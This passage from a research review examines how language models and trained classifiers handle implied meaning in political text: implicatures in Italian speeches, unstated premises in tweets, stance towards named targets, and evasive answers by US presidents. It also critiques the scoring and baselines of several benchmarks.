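| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 50 | 29 | 77 | 54 |

The two studies used different raters and passages, but the rise from 17 percent to more than 70 percent on presuppositions is too large for those differences to matter much. The researchers attribute it to the fact that presuppositions have triggers, so a model can learn to get from particular wording to the claim behind it. The example of the stalled country fits this explanation. After thousands of examples, a model has learned that "restarts" calls for a short statement that something has stopped, rather than a summary of the speech. Much of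 the zero-shot failure on presuppositions probably came from giving the wrong kind of answer in this way.

The fine-tuned models, however, explained only 4 and 7 out of 24 implicatures correctly, about the same share as GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning. Examples of the annotators' style did not solve this, which suggests that the difficulty is in working out what the speaker meant. With so small a sample, though, 7 out of 24 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15 and 50 percent.

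Some of the remaining errors are also debatable. One speaker dismissed "fake innovators" who, in the Italian, *assisterebbero* the country. According to the comment, fake innovators are assisting Italy, while both models answered that they are not. The researchers treat this as a misplaced negation. But the Italian conditional can mark a claim as merely alleged ("who supposedly assist"), and on that reading the models' answer is defensible.

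### Classifying implied content in the IMPOLS competition

Free explanations need human raters. A classification task only needs labels, which makes it easier to run as a competition. Gregori and colleagues organised one called IMPOLS in early 2026, with 2,637 excerpts from IMPAQTS. Each excerpt has a marked stretch of text, or span, and its surrounding context. There were three subtasks:

1. Decide whether the span contains questionable implied content.
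2. If it does, decide whether that content is an implicature or a presupposition.
3. For implicatures, decide whether they are particularized, generalized or conventional.

Two teams took part. For comparison, the organisers ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, using a short zero-shot prompt for each subtask. All scores in the table are macro-F1.

| Subtask | Test excerpts | Constant answer | Random guessing | Qwen2.5-7B, zero-shot | Best system |
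|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | 813 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| 2. Implicature or presupposition | 420 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| 3. Kind of implicature | 210 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

The organisers concluded that an LLM with a simple prompt cannot easily handle these tasks. The prompted model did no better than random guessing on any of them, while the trained systems did very well on the first two.

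A small generative model won the first subtask. In *Kenji-Endo*, Scozzaro, Rinaldi and colleagues trained a model with 130 million parameters from scratch on a modest collection of Italian text, then fine-tuned it as a classifier. For the second subtask, they submitted a version they had not fine-tuned for the task, giving it the excerpt followed by the word "Class:" and letting it continue the text. This version came last. The team suggests that the model lacked specialist knowledge of pragmatics, but the switch from fine-tuning to prompting could alone explain the drop.

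### How the winning encoder uses the marked span

The best system on the second and third subtasks came from Spezia, Ferrara and colleagues (2026), in *RES2 at IMPOLS 2026*. It is based on UmBERTo, the Italian encoder mentioned earlier. An ordinary encoder classifier summarises the whole excerpt in one vector, in which a short phrase like "not even on this matter" can get lost. The team's design gives the marked span a vector of its own:

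1. The program inserts one marker before the span and another after it.
2. UmBERTo reads the whole excerpt and produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token, so the vectors inside the span already reflect the context.
3. The vector of a special token at the start of the input represents the whole excerpt. Call it h_whole.
4. The average of the m token vectors between the markers represents the span: h_span = (h_1 + … + h_m) / m.
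5. The program joins the two end to end, which gives 1,536 numbers, and a small neural network turns these into a score for each label.
6. Five copies of the system, each trained on a different four fifths of the data, score the excerpt. The label with the best average score wins.

For the third subtask, the team trained one encoder on all three subtasks together, each with its own small network on top. The training procedure minimised a weighted sum of the three errors,

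L = 1.5 · L_1 + 0.5 · L_2 + 5 · L_3

so the third subtask mattered most, but the encoder could also learn from the larger sets of examples for the other two.

The third subtask has only 456 training excerpts, so the team tripled the training set by having Gemini 3.0 rewrite the context of each excerpt twice. They told it to leave the span untouched because changing the span could change the label, for instance by replacing a word that carries a conventional implicature. On the test, the system scored 0.64 with the synthetic excerpts and 0.41 without them. On the second subtask, which has 912 real training excerpts, the score rose only from 0.867 to 0.876, well within sampling error.

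A gain of 0.23 on 210 items is far too large to be chance. Some of it may come from longer training, since tripling the training set also tripled the number of examples in each pass and the team left the other settings unchanged. Whatever the cause, 456 real examples were not enough for this encoder to do much better than guessing. Much of the trained system's lead on the third subtask comes from text written by a prompted generative model.

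Its errors resemble those of the fine-tuned models that wrote explanations. On the second subtask, it misclassified 31 of the 210 implicatures as presuppositions. Of these, 29 were particularized implicatures, the kind that depends most on context. It rarely misclassified the other two kinds.

### Whether IMPOLS compares like with like

The gap between 0.34 and 0.88 is weak evidence about prompting in general, because the baseline, Qwen2.5-7B, was a small model from 2024. The team that beat it used Gemini 3.0, a far more capable model, to rewrite training excerpts, but neither that team nor the organisers report asking Gemini the competition's questions.

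The prompt also used the annotators' term for questionable content, "not bona fide true", without explaining it. The omission matters because the negative excerpts are full of ordinary implied content. In one of them, Giorgio Napolitano, then president of Italy, thanks Italians for the trust and support he has received. This presupposes that he received them, but the annotators saw nothing questionable in it. A model that answers "yes" because of this presupposition has correctly identified implied content, but its answer doesn't match the annotators' label.

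Definitions would probably help more on some tasks than others. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) describes tests on short English stories with an outline of Grice's theory added to the prompt. Two small models scored about 0.2 higher on irony but lower on recognising deceit. Like Qwen2.5-7B, other models have struggled with the second subtask's distinction between implicatures and presuppositions. Paci, Gregori and Panunzi mention an earlier study by Paci in which nine multilingual models stayed close to chance on this distinction under several kinds of prompt. Linguists define the distinction differently, so a model may need to know the annotators' definitions to do well.

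The baseline's 0.34 on the second subtask is about what a system would score by giving every excerpt the same label, so the model may have done nearly that. However, another system's score on this subtask raises doubt about how the organisers calculated the results. The organisers say that Scozzaro and colleagues' prompted system labelled every excerpt as an implicature, while the team's own paper says only that it predicted a single class. With 210 excerpts of each kind, its macro-F1 should be 0.33 in either case, but the published figure is 0.2226. Neither paper comments on the discrepancy.

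The system may have given one answer that was neither of the two labels, on an excerpt with a presupposition, and the scoring program may have treated this answer as a third label. The F1 for implicature would then be 2 · 210 / (419 + 210) = 0.668, the other two would be zero, and the average over three labels would be 0.2226, exactly that number. Neither paper confirms this explanation.

If this happened, the baseline scores may also be too low. A single stray answer from Qwen2.5-7B would have lowered its score on the second subtask from 0.50 to the published 0.34, which would make little difference because 0.50 is still guessing. On the first subtask, it would have lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.46, and 0.69 would mean that the model could detect questionable content fairly often even with an undefined term. Checking the baseline's individual answers would show whether this happened.

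The other score in the comparison, 0.95, also needs checking, because it is surprisingly high for a task in which annotators had to judge whether a politician was implying something in good faith. Gregori and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 1,305 negative excerpts or how they decided which words to mark in them. The corpus annotators marked a span only where they found questionable content, so the negative spans must have been chosen by a different method. If these spans tend to be longer than the positive ones, or to begin and end at different points in the sentence, a classifier can learn to recognise them without using what the speaker implies.

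Some evidence suggests that classifiers can rely on cues unrelated to meaning. Spezia and colleagues trained a classifier on the sound of the marked spans alone, using features such as pitch and timbre. It detected questionable content with a macro-F1 of 0.74, but the score fell to 0.53 when no speaker appeared in both the training and the validation data. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise voices, which helps only if some speakers have more questionable excerpts than others. A text classifier may similarly learn to recognise a politician's favourite phrases and topics. None of the IMPOLS papers reports scores for a text system tested on new speakers.

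It is unclear how much of the 0.95 these cues explain. A simple test would be to train a classifier on only the length and position of the span. If it scored well above 0.50, the first subtask would partly measure how the organisers marked their excerpts. The problem is less serious for the second subtask, where every span comes from the annotators.

In all three subtasks, the systems also received the exact spans of text to examine. An analyst with an unannotated speech would not have these spans, and Spezia and colleagues acknowledge that a practical version of their system would first have to find them.

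### Detecting arguments with an unstated part

The labelled tweets from Pastor and Oostdijk can be used to study detection without marked spans. The annotators looked for *enthymemes*, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Suppose someone refuses a COVID vaccine because they want to have children one day. That reason supports the refusal only if vaccines cause infertility, a premise the reader has to supply.

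In logical terms, the stated premises P do not entail the conclusion c. The annotator looks for a set of missing statements Δ such that

P ∪ Δ ⊢ c

which means that P and Δ together do entail c. This condition alone is too easy to meet, because adding "if P, then c" always works. The annotators therefore had to identify a familiar pattern of argument and fill in its missing part. One tweet says that people smugglers must be stopped and that the British government's New Plan for Immigration will target them. It fits the pattern "this goal is desirable, this action achieves it, so we should support the action", and the missing part is the conclusion.

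As in IMPAQTS, only some implied content counts. The missing statement must take a position on COVID-19 or immigration and be able to influence opinion. If it is neutral, the label is "none". Rhetorical questions count as explicit. Of the 1,482 tweets, 439 have an unstated premise, 63 have an unstated conclusion, and 980 have neither.

Pastor and Oostdijk trained four classifiers to distinguish tweets with an unstated part from other tweets, and tested them on 149 tweets set aside for this purpose. Two used only counts of words and word pairs. One of these labelled almost everything "none" and scored a macro-F1 of 0.39, while the other scored 0.58. DeBERTa, an encoder related to BERT, scored 0.65 when trained on the majority's labels.

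The fourth classifier was also DeBERTa, but it was trained on probabilities instead of single labels. A statistical procedure estimated each annotator's reliability and used it to calculate how likely each tweet was to contain an enthymeme. A tweet that divided the annotators might get a probability of 0.6 instead of a "yes". This version scored 0.68. It found 36 of the 51 enthymemes in the test set, five more than the version trained on majority labels, but raised slightly more false alarms. Five tweets are too few to show that the method is better, and the researchers had also changed the loss function. They describe the result as preliminary.

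The encoder's advantage over counting words is also modest. On the 1,333 tweets used for development, the better of the two word-counting classifiers scored 0.63, and the two versions of DeBERTa scored 0.68 and 0.69. The gap is probably real, but counting words was enough to get most of the improvement over random guessing, perhaps because enthymemes are more common with some topics and slogans than others.

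These scores are far below the 0.91 and 0.95 that the trained systems scored on the first IMPOLS subtask, although the training sets are of similar size. The tasks differ in many ways, including language, length and the annotators' definitions. The tweets' annotators also often disagreed, which limits how well any classifier can do. Still, both tasks involve judging whether a political text leaves something contentious unsaid, and the task without marked spans proved much harder, as one would expect if the spans in IMPOLS make detection easier.

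Pastor and Oostdijk did not test a prompted model, so there is no prompted score to compare with DeBERTa's. MediaEval's *Missing Pieces and Misinformation* (2026), a pilot task on finding enthymemes in social media posts, may provide one. A fair prompt for this task would have to state which implied content counts, since almost any argument has an unstated premise.

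## Testing whether a model can use the speaker and the event

After a mass shooting in the United States, members of both parties post the words "thoughts and prayers". Republicans normally use them to express sympathy, while Democrats often use them sarcastically to imply that Congress should pass gun laws instead of offering condolences. A reader needs to know who is speaking and what has just happened to tell the two meanings apart. Models tested on IMPAQTS-PID were given neither the speaker's name nor the date, so their scores don't measure whether a model can use such knowledge.

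In *We Demand Justice!*, Pujari, Wu and Goldwasser (2023) built two datasets to test whether a model can use the speaker and the event to interpret a political text. They call this ability *social context grounding*, which means connecting a text to the people, events and attitudes behind it.

### Unnamed targets and vague messages

In the first dataset, a model must work out whom a politician is talking about. During the Senate's hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court, the Democrat Earl Blumenauer tweeted "As if we needed more evidence", with only a hashtag to show the subject. The annotators judged the tweet negative about Kavanaugh and positive about two women it doesn't name, Julie Swetnick and Deborah Ramirez, who had accused him.

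The researchers started with 3,454 tweets by members of Congress about the Kavanaugh nomination, the George Floyd protests and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. They kept the 1,779 that came with a picture or video, because such tweets often leave the target out of the text. If the annotators looked at the pictures, they had information that the models lacked. Three annotators marked each tweet's targets, the sentiment towards each target, and some related people or groups that were not targets. A majority agreed on 865 tweets, which gave 5,891 items. Agreement was much better on sentiment (kappa 0.73) than on who the targets were (0.47). The researchers reserved the tweets about the Capitol attack for the test set, so the trained systems had to apply what they had learned from the other two events.

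For the second dataset, the researchers found 93 vague tweets with few or no names, such as "First, but not the last", and paired each with a party and events it could fit. Crowd workers wrote what each tweet would mean in that context, and 374 of their explanations passed review. The language models GPT-3 and GPT-NeoX generated another 365. For each of these 739 explanations, annotators picked three wrong ones from the same pool, giving 2,956 items to label "match" or "no match".

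The wrong explanations fail in different ways. Suppose a Republican posts "First, but not the last" when the United States leaves the Paris climate agreement. The right explanation is that the withdrawal is a welcome first step by the Trump administration. One wrong explanation is about a different event, Joe Biden's inauguration. Another fits the event but not the party, because it calls the withdrawal the first of many backward steps. A third says that America can now make progress without a global agreement holding it back. This fits both the party and the event but does not explain "first" or "last", so a model cannot reject it just by knowing what Republicans think.

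The test set has 580 of these items. The researchers kept one event, the verdict in Trump's second impeachment trial, entirely out of the training data, along with the Democratic messages on two events and the Republican messages on two. These unseen combinations account for 180 of the test items.

### How GPT-3.5 compared with trained systems

The prompted model was GPT-3.5, which the researchers call GPT-3. Its prompt included a short description of the event and the author's affiliation. The table gives the macro-F1 of the best system of each type.

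| System | Targets (1,009 items) | Sentiment (1,009) | Vague messages (580) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, at most | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Encoder without background text | 0.688 | 0.614 | 0.545 |
| Encoder with Wikipedia pages | 0.686 | 0.581 | 0.669 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.698 | 0.542 | 0.626 |
| GPT-3.5, four examples | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.619 |
| Encoder with context graph | 0.736 | 0.653 | 0.717 |

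The researchers concluded that language models are not a complete solution to this kind of task. The evidence is strongest on sentiment, where GPT-3.5 scored 0.11 below the best trained system and also below an encoder given no background text. On targets the gap is 0.04, which would be about the margin of error if all 1,009 items were independent. The real margin is larger because the items come from only about 150 tweets, with about seven items per tweet.

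Without background text, the encoder still scored a suspiciously high 0.688 on targets. It received the author, the event and the possible target, but no text describing them. The researchers attribute its score to some people and groups being targets far more often than others. GPT-3.5's 0.698 therefore doesn't show that it connected the tweets with the events.

A different problem with the scores on vague messages is that three quarters of the dataset's items are "no match". If the test set has the same ratio, a program that always answers "no match" would be right on 435 of 580 items, an accuracy of 75 percent. The best system's accuracy was 78.4 percent. Its macro-F1 of 0.717 is much better than the 0.43 that program would get, so the system did learn something, but its accuracy makes that hard to see.

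Some precision and recall figures also don't fit the macro-F1 beside them. The table's caption describes them as averages over both labels, but for the encoders with Wikipedia pages or a context graph, they work out exactly only if they cover the "match" label alone and the test has 145 "match" items. GPT-3.5's figures don't fit that split on either reading. With that split, its accuracy of 63.5 percent and average recall of 0.629 would give a macro-F1 of about 0.59, not 0.626. Its figures look more like results from a test with roughly equal classes. GPT-3.5 and the encoders may have answered different sets of items, in which case the gap between 0.626 and 0.717 means little.

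People find the vague messages easy to interpret. Annotators answered four-option multiple-choice questions about 97 of them, given a brief description of the event, and got 94.85 percent right. The best trained system scored 64.8 percent on what the researchers describe as the same questions. That score matches 46 out of 71 but no whole number out of 97, so the systems may have answered fewer questions. The dataset also favours people, because reviewers had already removed explanations they found implausible. GPT-3.5 has no score on these questions. During data collection, though, reviewers accepted 73 percent of the explanations GPT-3 wrote, compared with 80 percent of those written by crowd workers. GPT-3 had been given solved examples for the same event and party, which made the task easier.

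### What the context graph adds

The best trained systems use a method that *Understanding Politics via Contextualized Discourse Processing* (2020) introduced. An ordinary encoder with Wikipedia pages turns each page into a vector and hands the vectors to a classifier side by side. The newer method first lets the vectors influence one another:

1. A program builds a graph whose nodes are the author, the people and groups mentioned, the issues, the events, and documents such as tweets and Wikipedia pages.
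2. An encoder gives each node a starting vector based on its text.
3. A second network updates each node using the nodes it points to. In simplified form, the new vector of node *i* is

   h_i′ = Σ_j a_ij · V h_j

   where V is a learned matrix and the weights a_ij, which add up to 1, determine how much each neighbour counts.
4. The network learns useful weights by predicting links in the graph, for example whether a document belongs to an author.
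5. A classifier receives the updated vectors and chooses the label.

The links run only from an issue or event to the author's documents. The vector for a school shooting therefore reflects what that author has written about guns. The same shooting has different vectors for Kamala Harris and a Republican senator, whereas a Wikipedia page about it is the same for both.

The graph raised macro-F1 from 0.669 to 0.717 on vague messages and from 0.581 to 0.653 on sentiment. Some or all of this gain may come from extra information rather than the graph's structure, since the graph contained politicians' tweets about earlier events and the Wikipedia encoders had none. Giving those tweets to an ordinary encoder, or adding them to GPT-3.5's prompt, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

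### Stance towards a named target

Sentiment and stance can conflict. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which has a negative tone but supports the policy. A text about two rivals can also take a different stance towards each.

In *Stay Tuned*, Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025) tested whether models can distinguish such targets. They collected 626 tweets by ordinary users from around the 2020 presidential election, of which 250 mentioned only Biden, 250 only Trump, and 126 both. Two people rated the stance towards each candidate from −1 to 1, with high agreement (an intraclass correlation of 0.85). They also collected 20,442 tweets by members of Congress and labelled them by assuming that politicians favour their own party's candidate. On a sample of 200 tweets, these labels correlated at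 0.87 with human ratings.

The scores are correlations with these benchmarks, so they can't be compared with macro-F1. With a simple zero-shot instruction, GPT-4o's ratings of users' tweets correlated at 0.78 with the human ratings. VADER, a word-counting method, reached −0.10 for Biden on tweets that mentioned both men, which is no better than chance. GPT models also did poorly on those tweets when prompted for the sentiment of the text without a named target.

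The researchers then tried to improve the models in four ways. *In-target tuning* trained them on 500 other users' tweets with human ratings. *Cross-target tuning* trained them on the politicians' tweets, with party as the label, so no one had to rate tweets by hand. Few-shot prompting included four rated tweets in the prompt. For chain-of-thought prompting, the model rated the tweet, explained its rating, and then received the explanation as an example in a final prompt.

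In-target tuning gave the GPT models their highest correlations on users' tweets. For GPT-4o, few-shot prompting came close, and tuning's lead over the prompting methods was in several cases within the margin of error. Tuning made a clearer difference for the older GPT-3.5. On the politicians' tweets, chain-of-thought did not improve GPT-4o's correlations, which were 0.80 for Biden and 0.88 for Trump, compared with 0.80 and 0.89 for the simple instruction. GPT-4o had little room to improve on Trump, since human ratings agreed with party no more closely than its ratings did. All the tweets named at least one candidate, so these results don't show how the models handle a target they have to infer.

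### Adding background to the prompt

Telling a model more about the author or subject of an ambiguous tweet should help it interpret the tweet. Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) tested this with four open models in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*. The table gives the macro-F1 of GPT-OSS-20B, the strongest of the four on average, on two sets of English tweets. One set is about American COVID-19 policy, and the other, from the 2016 SemEval competition, is about subjects such as abortion and Hillary Clinton.

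| Zero-shot prompt | COVID-19 (1,017 tweets) | SemEval (859 tweets) |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet and target only | 0.651 | 0.625 |
| With the author's username | 0.710 | 0.672 |
| With the author's biography | 0.696 | 0.667 |
| With up to ten of the author's other tweets | 0.675 | 0.654 |
| With a short description of the target | 0.708 | 0.672 |
| With all of these and a note on the tweet | 0.711 | 0.634 |
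| Chain-of-thought, no background | 0.553 | 0.535 |

Across all four models, only the description of the target helped fairly consistently. Details about the author raised the average score on American COVID-19 policy but lowered it on tweets about company mergers and on German tweets about COVID-19 measures. For the German tweets, the researchers also determined whether each author was a politician, journalist, scientist or private citizen and, where possible, the author's party. Adding this information did not significantly improve results, even for politicians.

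Showing a model the author's other tweets corrected some errors and caused others. On the COVID-19 set, it changed 14 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's answers from wrong to right and 11 percent from right to wrong. More than 90 percent of the new wrong answers were "favor" or "against". When an author's other tweets expressed strong views, the model tended to misclassify neutral tweets as expressing them too.

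The gain from usernames is odd because most usernames reveal nothing about the user's views on masks or abortion. A few partisan names may account for it, or any extra line in the prompt may change how readily the model picks each label. Replacing each username with another user's would show which explanation is right.

Background text can also do harm by expressing an opinion of its own. Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, added Wikipedia excerpts to the prompts of eight models. On the COVID-19 tweets, GPT-4o mini fell from 0.629 to 0.535 and Qwen2.5-32B from 0.710 to 0.672. A fine-tuned BERT stayed at about 0.83. To find the cause, they had four of the models, one from each model family, judge the stance *s* of the added text *t*, and measured how much more often each model gave that answer for the tweets *x* when it also saw the text:

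net adoption rate = P(answer to x is s, with t) − P(answer to x is s, without t)

The average rate was positive in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the changes produced more errors than corrections. Telling the models not to adopt the stance of the added text didn't solve the problem.

This may explain why Beck and colleagues' target descriptions helped. They were short and mostly definitions, such as what a face mask is for. When the researchers instead had GPT-4o mini describe the target in relation to each tweet, average scores fell on every dataset. On the three datasets about people and public policy, the drop came from descriptions that contained opinionated words.

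### Telling the model who the speaker is

Gains can be much larger when the background contains the answer. In *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had seven models classify 200 posts from an old American political forum as left or right. The models were 34 to 42.5 percent accurate when given only the post, and 53.5 to 74 percent accurate when also given a profile of its author, which Gemini 2.0 Flash had written from the author's other posts.

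However, the profile includes a field for the author's political leaning, and the gold label is the affiliation the author declared on the forum. A model can therefore answer by copying the field without reading the post. The results lack a baseline showing how accurate the profile's label is on its own. The scores without a profile are also strangely low, since random guessing would get 50 percent. The published prompt allows the answer "unknown", which always counts as an error here. If the models often gave that answer for posts with no political content, the answer was reasonable, and part of the gain from profiles is only that the models guess more often.

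Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, tested whether data on a politician's institutional connections helps a model predict their ideology. They asked GPT-5 to place 225 members of the Swiss National Council on a scale from 0 (right) to 10 (left), and compared its answers with scores calculated from 1,000 votes in the 2015–2019 parliament. The basic prompt gave the member's name, party and party bloc. The extended prompt added data from a graph of the parliament, including the member's committees, canton and parliamentary group.

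| Method | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 0.75 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot, with a summary of the graph data | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5, three scored examples | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5, three scored examples and the summary | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Party's average score for every member | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the graph data mainly prevented some of the worst misjudgements. The estimate for one Social Democrat with a true score of 9.0 rose from 6.5 to 7.1. Three examples of other members' scores helped more than the graph did, probably because they showed GPT-5 how the scale works. GPT-5 also wrote the summaries, and some include a description of the party's ideology, which it could have supplied from memory.

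Giving every member their party's average score is far more accurate than any of the prompts. The comparison is a little unfair because the average uses the true scores, but it shows how little is left to infer once party is known. The variance of the scores is 7.44 and the squared error within parties is 0.20, so party alone accounts for 97 percent of the variance. GPT-5's prompt nevertheless included an instruction not to rely only on the party label. Knowing a politician's committees and canton may matter more in a parliament where members of the same party differ more.

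### Implicit stance and coded language

Newer models still do much worse when a text leaves its stance or target implicit. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, had GPT-4o-mini rate stance items from 0 to 4 on seven kinds of difficulty, including whether the text mentions the target, how indirect it is and how much background it requires. They combined the ratings into one index:

SICI = 0.65 · (mean rating / 4) + 0.35 · (highest rating / 4)

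Among 1,960 items that express a stance, accuracy was 0.76 for those scoring below 0.45, 0.61 for the middle group and 0.32 for those scoring 0.70 or above. One of the seven ratings measures how debatable the gold label is, so some of the decline reflects doubtful labels rather than difficult inferences.

GPT-4o-mini's errors also changed, from answering "against" too often on easy items to answering "none" too often on hard ones. Of 87 hard SemEval tweets that opposed their target, it labelled 68 "none". GPT-4o had a better overall macro-F1, 0.74 compared with about 0.61, but chose "none" even more often on hard items.

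Niu and Zhang tried to fix this on the 187 hardest SemEval tweets with more elaborate prompts. The plain zero-shot prompt got 58 percent right, not far above the score for always answering "none", which is the correct label for about half the tweets. None of the other methods did better. Adding Wikipedia text also gave 58 percent, while few-shot examples and a debate between several copies of the model each gave 47 percent. The researchers suspect that many of these tweets can't be resolved without the conversation they came from, which Wikipedia doesn't contain.

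Fine-tuned models have similar trouble. In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026), where models had to find the target themselves, two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models were worse at identifying the target and judging the stance when the target was implicit than when it was explicit. *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025) lists missed sarcasm and reading too much into a few cues among the main types of error.

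Coded language is implicit language that the speaker wants only some listeners to understand. A *dogwhistle* is an expression with an innocent meaning for the general public and another, often hateful, for an in-group. In 2023, Mendelsohn and colleagues used a glossary of about 300 dogwhistles to test whether a language model could explain their hidden meanings. *IYKYK* (2025) reports that the model did better when the prompt defined the term "dogwhistle". This fits the Italian tests, where leaving a term undefined may have lowered prompted models' scores. Results from outside politics suggest that newer models still differ in how readily they flag expressions as coded. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a test on coded Chinese reviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash found most of the coded expressions but raised more false alarms, while DeepSeek-V3.2 best balanced detection against false alarms.

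A glossary test mostly measures whether a model has seen the term explained before. Determining whether a particular speaker is using the term in its coded sense is harder, and again depends on who the speaker is.

### Varying the speaker and the event

The most direct test keeps the words the same and changes only the context. In an invented example, a politician posts "Enough is enough". The tester offers the same four explanations each time, and each is right in one context:

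| Speaker | After a mass shooting | After record border crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Congress should restrict guns | The government should stop detaining families |
| Republican | Courts should punish violent criminals harder | The government should close the border |

A model that ignores the context and always gives the same answer scores 25 percent. One that uses only the event, or only the party, scores 50 percent. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) shows that GPT-4o picks up partisan signals even from everyday vocabulary, so it may guess who is speaking when the prompt doesn't say. These signals are hard to remove, but if the words stay fixed, a consistent change in the answers must come from the context.

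The speaker is a better test than the event, because a rule that counts shared words can identify the event by matching "border" with "border". A phrase should count as solved only if the model chooses the right explanation for both speakers on the same event. Random guessing between the two relevant explanations succeeds a quarter of the time, while a model that ignores the speaker never succeeds.

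Pujari and colleagues tested items in which they had switched the party, but the correct answer to all of these was "no match", so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 100 percent. Their encoder with Wikipedia pages scored 88 percent, and the one with fixed context-graph vectors scored 85 percent. The difference probably just reflects how often each answered "match". Scoring each original item together with its switched version would have avoided this problem.

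Testers also need statements whose meaning should not change with the speaker. Otherwise a model can do well by attributing standard party views to every speaker. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2018) showed human coders statements with different Austrian party names attached. Coders rated a statement more positively if it seemed to come from the Greens and more negatively if it seemed to come from the far-right FPÖ, while the names of centrist parties made no difference. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) adapts the experiment for language models by showing each model all 200 statements five times, once with each of four party names and once with no party name. Unlike a human coder, a model queried separately each time does not remember the statements from earlier rounds.

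Politicians who break with their party provide another check. If a Republican who has voted for gun control posts "Enough is enough" after a shooting, the party label suggests one reading and the voting record another. The tester can run the prompt with the politician's voting record, without it, and with an unrelated politician's record of similar length. If the unrelated record produces the same improvement, the improvement can't be due to the information in the politician's own record.

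The number of different phrases matters more than the number of items, as with items from the same speech or interview. The 93 vague messages in Pujari and colleagues' dataset produced about 32 items each. At that rate, the 580 test items come from only about 18 messages.

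## Testing whether a model can recognise an evasive answer

When an answer seems unrelated to the question, Grice's listener assumes that the speaker is cooperating and looks for an implied reply, but in a political interview there may be none. *I Never Said That* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of five studies in which politicians gave clear replies to only 39 to 46 percent of the questions in television interviews, compared with 70 to 89 percent for other people. To recognise an evasive answer, a reader has to work out what the interviewer asked for and whether the answer states or implies it. CLARITY, the 2026 competition mentioned earlier, tests whether models can do this with answers by US presidents.

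### Three clarity levels and nine evasion labels

The competition uses a scheme that Thomas and colleagues adapted from research on political interviews. The scheme has nine *evasion labels*, each belonging to one of three *clarity levels*. The table shows them with invented answers to the question "Will you sign the tax bill, and when?"

| Clarity level | Evasion label | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
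| Clear Reply | Explicit | "Yes, on Friday." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "I've cleared Friday for the signing ceremony." |
| Ambivalent | General | "We're looking at every way to help taxpayers." |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "Yes, I'll sign it." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "The bill matters, but ask the Senate why it took a year." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Our troops did a magnificent job this week." |
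| Clear Non-Reply | Declining to answer | "I won't announce that today." |
| Clear Non-Reply | Claims ignorance | "I don't know yet." |
| Clear Non-Reply | Clarification | "Which tax bill do you mean?" |

Each evasion label belongs to one clarity level, so a program can look up the level from the label. The "clear non-reply" level is for speakers who openly withhold what the question asked for. A president who admits to not knowing therefore gives a "clear non-reply", while one who ignores the question altogether gives an "ambivalent" answer, so the levels do not rank answers by how much they reveal. Few readers would guess this from the names, and a prompt that leaves the levels undefined partly tests whether the model's answers happen to follow an unusual convention.

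*ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tan and Thien, 2026) discusses a real exchange in which a journalist asked a president, "Would you campaign against Senator Joe Lieberman on Iraq?" and the president replied, "I'm going to stay out of Connecticut." The reply contains no yes or no, but a reader who knows that Lieberman represented Connecticut can infer that the president won't campaign against him, which makes the answer Implicit. A reader who misses the connection, or thinks it too weak to count as an answer, will choose Dodging. Two annotators chose Dodging and one chose Implicit, but their labels match at the clarity level because both belong to Ambivalent.

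Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, also chose Implicit. Tan and Thien counted this as an error because they scored against the annotators' majority label. It would be correct under the rules on SemEval's *CLARITY* page, which accept a match with any annotator's evasion label.

### Which labels people confuse

The training data come from 287 interviews given between 2006 and 2023 by George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden. ChatGPT split questions with several parts into separate items, and three annotators checked the splits and labelled the answers. Each annotator labelled about 1,150 of the 3,445 items, so most training labels reflect one person's judgement. All three annotators labelled each public test item.

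Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64 for the clarity levels and 0.48 for the evasion labels. Annotators almost never confused clear replies with clear non-replies (0.97). They agreed less on whether an answer was ambivalent or a clear reply (0.65), and on whether it was ambivalent or a clear non-reply (0.71). The 2026 report on the competition swaps the last two figures.

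Tan and Thien report that, on the 308 public test items, annotators disagreed most often over whether an answer was General or Implicit (24 items), Explicit or Implicit (23), or Deflection or Dodging (16). The first two disagreements directly concern implied meaning, because they are about whether a vague answer implied a reply and whether a reply was direct enough to count as stated.

The annotators also differed widely in what they counted as a clear reply. Sage and Greco report that, of the same 308 answers, one annotator labelled 106 as Explicit, another 80 and the third 53, so no model can match all three.

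The annotators chose the same evasion label for only 125 of these answers but agreed on the clarity level for 224 (Tzouvaras, Skianis and Voulodimos, 2026, *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6*). Clarity is therefore easier to score well on, partly because annotators who disagree about what the president implied often still choose the same clarity level.

### What the 2024 baselines measured

Thomas and colleagues tested models on the items that all three annotators had labelled. The competition report later listed the best results under two headings, "clarity" and "evasion". All scores are macro-F1.

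| Model | "Clarity" | "Evasion" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), zero-shot | 0.41 | 0.48 |
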